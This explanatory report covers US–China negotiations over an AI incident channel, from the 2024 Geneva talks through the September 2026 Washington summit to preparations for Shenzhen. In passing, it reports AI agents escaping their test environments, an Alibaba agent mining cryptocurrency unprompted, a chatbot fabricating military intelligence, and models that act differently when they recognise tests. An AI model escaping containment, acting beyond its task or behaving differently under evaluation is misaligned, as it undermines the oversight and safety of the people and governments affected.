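# Doubts in October 2026 about a US–China AI agreement at Shenzhen, and what the November summit produced

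## What the two governments had agreed on AI before September 2026

In October 2026 the United States and China were negotiating how each would warn the other of a serious incident involving artificial intelligence (AI). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, China, in November, alongside the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies that China hosted that year. Many experts and news outlets doubted that the summit would produce a substantive agreement, meaning a text that both governments accept and that specifies what each must do, when, and who is responsible.

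Nothing the two governments had agreed on AI before September came close to meeting that standard. How much this should have lowered hopes for Shenzhen depends on why the earlier efforts achieved so little.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, had agreed the previous November at Woodside, California, that their experts should meet about the risks of advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and the Commerce Department also sent officials. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

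The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project, and each published its own account. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans had raised China's "misuse" of AI, without elaborating, and that the Chinese had protested against American "restrictions and pressure". The main restrictions were export controls, the US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington defends them on national security grounds, while Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold back China's development.

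Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that the talks stalled because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy people who wanted the export controls lifted (Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). This slightly oversimplifies, since China also sent its technical ministries. But they only supported the foreign ministry's North America department, which was in charge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The two governments also disagreed about who should make the rules, as China wanted the United Nations at the centre and the United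 States would not endorse that.

Few people have claimed that the talks achieved much. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the official talks "modest". Jake Sullivan, who had good reason to defend the meeting as Biden's national security adviser, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it produced no significant results. He maintains, however, that the delegations identified areas of risk that needed more work.

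### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months later Biden and Xi met in Lima, on the margins of that year's APEC meeting, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting and may differ from the other side's, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains the same commitment. The ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account by a spokesperson, also matches the American readout on a vaguer point, that both countries should be prudent in developing military AI.

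Sullivan has since called this a joint statement, but the two governments issued parallel readouts. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* pointed out soon afterwards that the agreement is not binding and left the meaning of "autonomy" for later. The wording covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not software that detects incoming missiles or ranks targets and so shapes what the person making the decision sees.

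In September 2024 about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a broader formula, which called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The United States had also hesitated. It had made a similar commitment with France and Britain, but in November 2023 it cut the clause from its own political declaration on military AI, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.

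The statement named no responsible office, timetable or means of checking compliance. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that one has to start somewhere, with basic principles. He would not predict further steps, and he said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)).

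The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly any reasonable person would want to hand nuclear weapons to an AI system. That delay is the most useful fact about the sentence for judging the later doubts. Sullivan gives two reasons for it: Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would open a gap between Beijing and Moscow. The two governments still reached the agreement while they were quarrelling openly over chips.

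Then official contact on AI lapsed. RSIS (2024), a Singapore institute, had warned just after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Geopolitechs described the new administration as lukewarm about them, and the bargaining moved to chip exports. Discussion continued mainly in Track Two talks, unofficial meetings where scholars, former officials and technical experts from both countries can develop ideas but cannot commit their governments. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* reports that participants in some of these talks, which involved major AI companies, said they covered the safety of the most advanced models, technical guardrails and strategic stability.

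### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and this time AI was on the agenda. This was largely because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed major software vulnerabilities, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Anyone with access to such a model can use it to repair the flaws it finds or to exploit them.

In a CNBC (2026) interview broadcast on 14 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the first public account of what the leaders intended. He said the two countries would set up "a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. He added that the United States could have these discussions because it was in the lead, and that he did not think they would be happening if China were equally far ahead.

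The formal record contains much less on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has nothing on it, though it lists many other deliverables, the results that officials prepare before a summit for the leaders to announce. These include 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also left out the AI dialogue when he described the summit's common understandings to the press (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026)). Beijing confirmed the dialogue only on 19 May, when the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at a daily briefing.

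Guo described a different purpose from Bessent's. He said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government-to-government dialogue, and that as leading AI powers their countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, for the good of civilisation and the international community (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He did not mention non-state actors. Bessent had described a security arrangement against third parties, which two rivals can in principle pursue without much trust in each other. Guo's version was broad enough to cover almost anything. Given the Chinese delegation's complaints in Geneva, "development" might well include access to chips, though he did not say so.

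Some of this difference was due to Chinese reticence. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). As late as September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that her government had yet to state a clear agenda in public, which left the Americans to supply most of the proposals (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

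The American side also sent mixed messages. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said he wanted some but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

### The argument over talking at all

Supporters of the talks in May mostly wanted them to be small. Singer proposed starting with how to test models for extreme risks, including the use of "red teams", which deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving to find its weaknesses. He thought the timing was better than in 2024 because China had begun to take such risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, had built its own evaluations, and an Anthropic co-founder said their results resembled his company's. Singer rejected any trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. If Beijing still mainly wanted that trade, the problem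 from the Geneva talks remained.

Opinion in the US Senate did not follow party lines. Semafor reported that the Republican James Lankford favoured a dialogue and that the Democrat Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to one once he had seen the details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Singer partly answered that worry by saying that neither side should disclose how it coaxes sensitive data out of models or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, and that the government should settle the limits with the companies beforehand. Exchanges about testing methods also carry more of this risk than a bare warning that something has gone wrong, although even a warning reveals a weakness.

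Chinese scholars were similarly cautious. Their views, which are not official policy, appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects, such as a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wanted to expand the Lima sentence into detailed operational rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also listed incident reporting, but only on reciprocal terms, saying that China would not accept being brought into review or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. An incident channel, through which either government would tell the other of a serious AI incident, therefore already had Chinese advocates four months before the leaders took it up in Washington in September.

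Kyle Jaros of the University of Notre Dame thought the May summit in Beijing had produced little of substance and, given the depth of mistrust, could not have produced much. His comment appears in *ACF Voices on the Trump-Xi Beijing Summit* (2026), a collection of short assessments from the Institute for America, China, and the Future of Global Affairs. In the same collection, Graham Webster of Stanford found the lack of concrete results unsurprising because Trump and Xi expected to meet up to three more times that year, so neither had to finish anything in May. For that reason, the Beijing result was weak evidence about what would follow, but the same excuse would be harder to use in November.

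By July, former US officials were arguing that the talks served American security whatever China conceded, because they gave the United States insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By this reasoning, the talks could succeed without producing an agreed text.

### How AI incidents became a matter for diplomats

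Bessent had suggested that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not. Quartz (2026) reported on 21 July that the two sides were planning talks for September, and that China's foreign ministry had not commented publicly on the subject since confirming the dialogue after the summit.

Meanwhile, the dispute over technology got worse. In May, The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) noted that the White House had already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Then the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the leading American models. The argument in Washington turned to distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, which US officials accuse Chinese companies of doing without permission. Bessent floated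 sanctions on Chinese AI firms, and China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards. Kimi K3 was also awkward for Bessent's case for the dialogue, which rested on a comfortable American lead.

Over the same months, AI systems began causing problems across companies and national borders. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an openly available model from the Chinese firm Z.ai helped contain it. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* counts two such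 breakouts over the summer and says they gave the planned talks the agenda they had lacked.

Diplomats worry that governments will misread such events. If an AI system built in one country breaks into a network in the other, the targeted government may have little time to work out whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. Each side is quick to suspect the other because it knows that the other hacks it. In Beijing the two leaders had traded complaints about cyberattacks, and Trump said afterwards that he had told Xi the Americans did a lot that China did not know about.

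The existing crisis lines were poorly suited to AI incidents. The defence telephone link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from July 2026. Politics had also kept the existing lines from working during crises, and could do the same to a new line for AI. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and again after the Hainan air collision in 2001, and China left the defence link unused during the balloon incident of 2023.

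It would also need a shared idea of what counts as an AI incident, which the older lines did not supply. Without one, the two governments could not set a notification threshold, the rule for how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren put common definitions first among the tasks of the standing body they proposed in September, ahead of notification procedures and joint review after an incident. They modeled the body on the regular maritime safety meetings between the two militaries, which they credit to a narrow scope, a fixed schedule and a practical use for both sides.

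## September 2026: doubts before the Washington summit, and what it produced

By mid-September the two governments had held no separate talks on AI, though American officials had wanted at least one round before Xi came to Washington. According to The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), the Americans' priority was a joint working group of officials with both technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI instead became one item in a trade meeting four days before the Washington summit of 24 and 25 September.

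### A bad fortnight for a deal

The news in early September gave forecasters reasons for pessimism. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency said that Chinese AI labs were methodically harvesting data from their American rivals and that Beijing probably knew about it. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was standard industry behaviour and threatened to retaliate if Washington penalised the labs. Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese labs were routing users to its Claude model to collect the exchanges as training data.

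On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that this would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep the most advanced chips from China and crack down on distillation and smuggling. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". Trump rejected the slowdown too, because he thought the United States was ahead and wanted it to stay there. Chinese officials already suspected that American talk of AI safety was a pretext for preserving an American lead, and Amodei's essay openly combined AI safety with preserving that lead.

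Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was much more optimistic. He told Fortune on the same day that Trump and Xi should both get the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI. "I don't think this is hard," he said, describing the deal as "like a one-page document". The text could be short, as the Lima commitment had been. But Altman wanted the two countries to stop putting control of the technology at risk in their race to dominate it, and each would need some assurance that the other was also holding back.

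### What the forecasters expected

On 14 September, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which continued, "Don't count them out either." By then, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

The Associated Press was almost as guarded three days later. Its reporter Chan Ho-him wrote in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), published by ABC News, that any agreements might be superficial but could be the start of something larger. His main reason for doubt was competition, since each country wanted a decisive advantage and Trump was warning that regulation would help China. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told him that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that the leaders did not need one. She said it would be enough for them to acknowledge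 that AI endangers both countries, because that would give their officials political room to work.

On 18 September John Ruwitch reported that experts thought the chances of Trump and Xi changing the dynamic between their countries on AI were "dim". His report, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), was about the Washington summit, then six days away. He described a cycle of fierce competition and mistrust, with American accusations of distillation and Chinese anger about chip restrictions. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told him that both sides feared chokepoints and being held back, which made AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss, although she thought none was more important.

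Ruwitch also found that the two governments worried about different things. The Americans tended to focus on cyber vulnerabilities and losing control of AI, while the Chinese thought about regime stability and making their own hardware. This difference would remain an obstacle even if the two sides trusted each other completely. An incident channel partly avoids the problem, because a government can ask for a warning about an event without agreeing on which long-term danger is worst. But the two sides must still agree on which events deserve a warning.

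Most of Ruwitch's report covered Track Two talks, where the mood was better. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said that years of quiet discussion had made the Lima sentence possible, and that Chinese participants now accepted that AI was too important not to discuss, even where China was behind. Sacks had encountered a sense of "shared vulnerability" in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, warned that such talks could gain time and lay groundwork but could not replace leadership, which he thought was missing.

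The next day the technology site The Next Web ran a preview headlined *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In it, Alina Maria Stan pointed out that the leaders had signed nothing on AI in Beijing in May and that even the chips Washington had licensed for China were not reaching the country. This was a fair reading of the record, although May was a weak precedent.

The Economist made the most detailed forecast of the group, in an article that other sites had republished by 20 September. It reported that neither side expected a breakthrough. It foresaw at most a pair of parallel statements reaffirming the nuclear commitment and declaring common concerns about AI running wild, bioterrorism and cyber-fraud. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the magazine he was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. He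 thought each country might take its own safety steps after the summit and possibly share more information. He considered a concrete bilateral step such as the working group unlikely, and said it might take an accident or a crisis to bring one about.

The Economist mainly blamed distrust, but it also reported that the Americans had trouble working out whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI. Seth Center, who had helped lead the American side in Geneva, said that China's heavily "scripted" diplomacy did not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. Americans who had taken part in the earlier talks wanted counterparts with the authority to bargain, not just to repeat prepared points. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing suggested that the Communist Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI, the kind of body it uses to centralise decisions that involve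 several agencies.

The same article contained evidence against its own headline. China had often demanded looser chip controls as a condition for talking about AI, but an adviser to the Chinese government said it might no longer need to, because Chinese labs had released a run of impressive models since April. China had also had its own scares. Alibaba had disclosed that one of its coding agents mined cryptocurrency without being told to, and in September American researchers revealed a hacking tool that could take over millions of accounts on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. After thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

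### New York, 20 September: the alert proposal

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that they used JPMorgan's headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown. All four were economic officials, and most of what they announced was about trade.

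Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" under which each government would tell the other about AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). He wanted the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparent", and he presented the idea as a means of communication, not a treaty.

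Scholars in both countries had suggested a similar incident channel months before, but Bessent was the first to offer one officially, from one government to the other. His version set a rough threshold for notification, since an incident had to matter for national security. It did not specify who would judge that or how quickly they would have to report it.

Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. According to the older view of Chinese priorities, the exclusion gave Beijing a good reason to refuse. It also made the American offer easier to evaluate, because Beijing could accept or reject the alerts without first settling the chip dispute.

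Beijing did neither at first. Li said the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment but did not mention the American proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again on AI but set no date, place or format. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, called the mechanism an "initial outcome" that set a precedent for other countries. That was premature, because only the Americans had described the mechanism. On 23 September, NPR's *China and the U.S. agree to talk about AI safeguards* (2026) still listed mistrust and very different priorities as the obstacles the two countries had to overcome.

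### The summit and its two readouts

Trump himself lowered expectations early on 24 September, hours before his talks with Xi, when he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. The Associated Press quoted the post in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Bloomberg concluded that he expected no moves on guardrails at the summit, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

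His account of China's position was at best half right. Both leaders had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow AI down. But Xi argued at the White House meeting that AI should stay under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026), while Trump resisted curbs.

Greer gave the clearest explanation of what the Americans wanted in an interview with Al Jazeera on 25 September. He said that no government has a department of AI, so an official with a problem may not know whom to call. He compared the proposed link to the one between the Kremlin and the White House in the Cold War, and expected another meeting on AI within a month. Separately, he told American media that the negotiations did not really cover the best US chips, which he called "crown jewels". Both sets of remarks appear in Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi*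 (2026).

Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, attributes another remark to Greer, that the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". Taken literally, this conflicts with what the White House published late that Friday night. The two are consistent if Greer meant that the leaders had added nothing to the proposal of 20 September, which is also the natural reading of Trump's wish to leave things where they were.

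The White House published its summit fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11.30 p.m. Washington time on 25 September. Beijing did not comment at once, but Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on 26 September. AI was the seventh item, after drug enforcement and before a pair of giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times report, quotes the two AI passages side by side. Each is three sentences long, and they match almost word for word.

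| | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| AI dialogue | The two countries "established" it, to exchange views on risks and benefits | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it, for the same purpose |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

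The most visible difference is over the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and that week he had told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would use "super intelligence" instead. He wrote on 25 September that Xi "seemed to like" the change. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House then went further and said the two leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. The difference could matter when officials write definitions. The White House evidently meant AI in general, but specialists normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A channel limited to incidents involving such systems would exclude nearly everything that had alarmed the two governments over the summer.

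The American wording, "by" November, allowed for a round in October, which fits Greer's expectation of a meeting within a month. The Chinese wording, "in" November, placed the round in the same month as the Shenzhen summit. Both texts call it the "next" exchange, so the two governments presumably counted the New York talks as an earlier one.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). China's list does not include this. The United States had raised misuse in Geneva and again in May, so the two positions had moved closer on paper. But the word can cover very different fears. In an essay of 13 September, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, had accused "hostile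 forces" of spreading political rumours with AI-generated content and had said that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. Bessent had been worried about misuse by non-state actors.

### What the texts left undefined

The agreement's main gap was that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) noticed this within hours in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, likewise found no definition of an incident in the fact sheet.

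The published wording was looser than Bessent's proposal. On 20 September he had described a notification mechanism for incidents affecting national security. Six days later both governments were describing a "communication channel" for incidents, which, unlike a notification mechanism, does not imply that anyone has a duty to notify. The new wording also omitted the reference to national security, which had been the only hint of a threshold.

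Neither passage on AI names a responsible office in either capital, so Greer's question about whom to call remained unanswered. The passages also don't set a time limit for a warning, specify its contents, or explain how the receiving government could ask questions. They don't mention the working group the Americans had wanted. The two governments had agreed that a channel should exist but had settled almost nothing about what either must do with it, so the result fell short of a substantive agreement.

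The same two documents are more specific on other subjects. Both give a figure of $30 billion for the goods eligible for lower tariffs in each direction, and the White House said China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The Chinese list commits the two armed forces to concluding a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communication as soon as possible, but it contains no such commitment for AI incidents.

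The Americans soon set limits on the dialogue too. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump, leaving the White House on 26 September, said he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese efforts. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That attitude is compatible with a bare incident channel, which requires no sharing of technology, but would be much harder to reconcile with anything more ambitious, such as joint testing of models.

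### How the first forecasts fared

Most of the September forecasters were right about the main question. NPR's experts had doubted that the summit would change the dynamic of competition and mistrust, and it did not. The talks left chip controls alone, neither readout's passage on AI resolved the dispute over distillation, and Trump boasted about the American lead before the weekend ended. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the difficult questions still unresolved. The Atlantic Council was also right to warn against expecting a slowdown, as Trump said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

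The Associated Press came closest with its guess of superficial agreements that might start something larger. Its report after the summit, published in Fortune as *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), described no major breakthroughs and called the Chinese statement "light on details". But it also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Sacks got a very mild version of the acknowledgement she had asked for, since both governments put the word "risks" in writing. Trump undercut it the next day by comparing fears about AI to "hoaxes".

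The Economist predicted shared principles and no concrete mechanism, but the summit produced nearly the reverse. China's list does not repeat the nuclear commitment, and neither passage on AI mentions bioterrorism, cyber-fraud or rogue models. Yet both governments endorsed a bilateral channel, which is closer to the kind of concrete step Jiang had thought unlikely. His remark that it might take an accident looks more accurate, given how many incidents that summer had involved AI agents, though nobody has shown that these persuaded Beijing.

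The speed is also a reason to be cautious about mistrust as an explanation. The Lima sentence took over a year, while the incident channel was in both readouts six days after the Americans proposed it, without any concession on chips. This supports the Chinese adviser's view that Beijing no longer needed to link the two, although Beijing also got tariff cuts and a two-month extension of the trade truce, which may have helped. A simpler explanation is that the channel was easy to accept because it committed neither side to much.

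Altman's prediction came true, though presumably not as he intended. The Associated Press described the whole Chinese statement, which also covered pandas, as one page long. The only AI date in the statement was November, for the next round of the AI dialogue, and neither government said that the incident channel had to be working by then.

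## October 2026: what the negotiators were preparing for Shenzhen

After the Washington summit, officials had less than eight weeks to turn one sentence about an incident channel into something their leaders could announce. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very tight. The two countries therefore left the details for the November round of the AI dialogue.

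Bessent gave a similar impression on 3 October. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. This sounds odd, since he had announced such a proposal two weeks earlier and both governments had since endorsed a channel. Most likely, the leaders had agreed to have a line, but the Americans still had to negotiate the rules for using it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been more cautious on 22 September, before the leaders met. He called an AI warning hotline an early-stage idea that was out of reach for now, according to *鲁比奥：将与中国探讨建设AI预警热线* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

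### The agenda for November

On 23 October the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the two sides were discussing how to make cooperation on AI a "potential deliverable" for the leaders in Shenzhen. Its headline, which cited unnamed sources, described a race to shape the agenda. The Star in Malaysia also ran the article, as *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Less than four weeks before the summit, the deliverable was still uncertain and could turn out to be very small, so the news was compatible with both hope and doubt.

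Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks and a way of communicating about incidents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報). By 17 November the governments had still not announced a separate date for that round (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). If officials met only a day or two before their leaders, they would have almost no time to resolve a disagreement, so negotiators needed to draft most of any detailed summit text in October.

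Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the Americans wanted. He told Axios that the September talks had covered AI agents that escape human control and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also thought Beijing had underestimated its own open models, which anyone can download and adapt. By November he had added two subjects to the expected American agenda: checks on advanced models before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. The governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

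At a Brookings Institution event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described what technical exchanges might cover, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two sides could compare how they measure the risk of losing control of a model and how they test systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test. He also wanted them to discuss how to build "sandboxes", or closed test environments, that models cannot escape.

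Beijing published no comparable list. The closest substitute is Yuyuan Tantian's account, which set out at least three realistic directions for November after conversations with people in both countries. These are the outlet's own suggestions and do not commit the government, but they show what people close to the Chinese state found acceptable to discuss.

Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to begin by agreeing on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. It argued that the two governments could not coordinate on anything more complicated without this agreement. Americans outside government, including Godek and Elmgren, had reached much the same view. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI* (2026) listed a way to define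 urgent safety concerns among the possible results of the dialogue.

Yuyuan Tantian's most specific suggestion was on incidents. It wanted the governments to settle which events each side must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them does not comply. It used the Chinese word for notification throughout and warned against leaving the arrangement as a verbal promise, which gives some reason to doubt that Beijing had insisted on the softer word "communication" in the September texts. On this point, the state-linked Chinese outlet asked for more than any American official had offered in public.

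The remaining suggestion was to place AI governance in a wider framework of exchanges between China and the United States. As part of this, Yuyuan Tantian said that China should participate fully in discussions about AI and that more countries should have a say, because unsafe models and deepfakes would harm whole societies. This suggestion was the most likely to cause friction, since Kratsios had already ruled out any drift toward global governance, although Rubio had said that Washington would discuss the hotline with other countries too. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator interviewed by Yuyuan Tantian, suggested that his state could move first and build trust while the federal government moved more slowly, though California could not answer a crisis call on Washington's behalf.

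The two agendas overlapped most on incidents, which is why the incident channel was the best candidate for a substantive agreement.

### How an incident channel would work

If an AI agent being tested by an American company escaped onto the internet and broke into a Chinese port's computers, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether it was an attack. The channel would be useful if Washington could reach them with a credible explanation before they decided. The negotiators may have privately agreed on some of what this would require, but by the end of October neither government had published any rules beyond the short September texts.

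Somebody must first detect the escape, and the company would probably notice before its government did. In October the American government's reviews of new models were still voluntary, as Bessent acknowledged. Unless domestic rules require the company to report an escape, Washington may have nothing to pass on. Detection is harder with open models. Bessent estimated that Chinese ones were 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as the American models and said that anyone in the world could import them without guardrails. If criminals in a third country adapt such a model, its developer and Beijing may not see what they do with it.

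One country is sometimes better placed to notice an incident involving the other country's models. Bessent cited a case in which Kimi, Moonshot AI's model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He later described the channel roughly as one in which each government would report only on its own country's models, which would miss some of these cases. The governments had not said publicly whether either had to look for incidents or make companies report them.

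Next, officials have to judge how serious the event is. A near miss from the spring of 2026 shows why this is difficult. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), retells a CNN report of 18 September about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst realised the intelligence was baseless.

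No AI system had escaped and nobody had come to harm. This event would rank at the bottom of a scale based on actual damage but near the top of one based on what nearly happened. The governments would have to choose between the two scales or combine them. In October, a common scale was only a proposed topic for November.

The notification threshold then determines which grades of incident require a warning. If it is too low, serious warnings get lost among trivial ones. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by 9 August, 306 of them in July, according to Huxiu. Most did no real damage. If the threshold is too high, neither side uses the line until the damage is obvious and a warning is much less useful.

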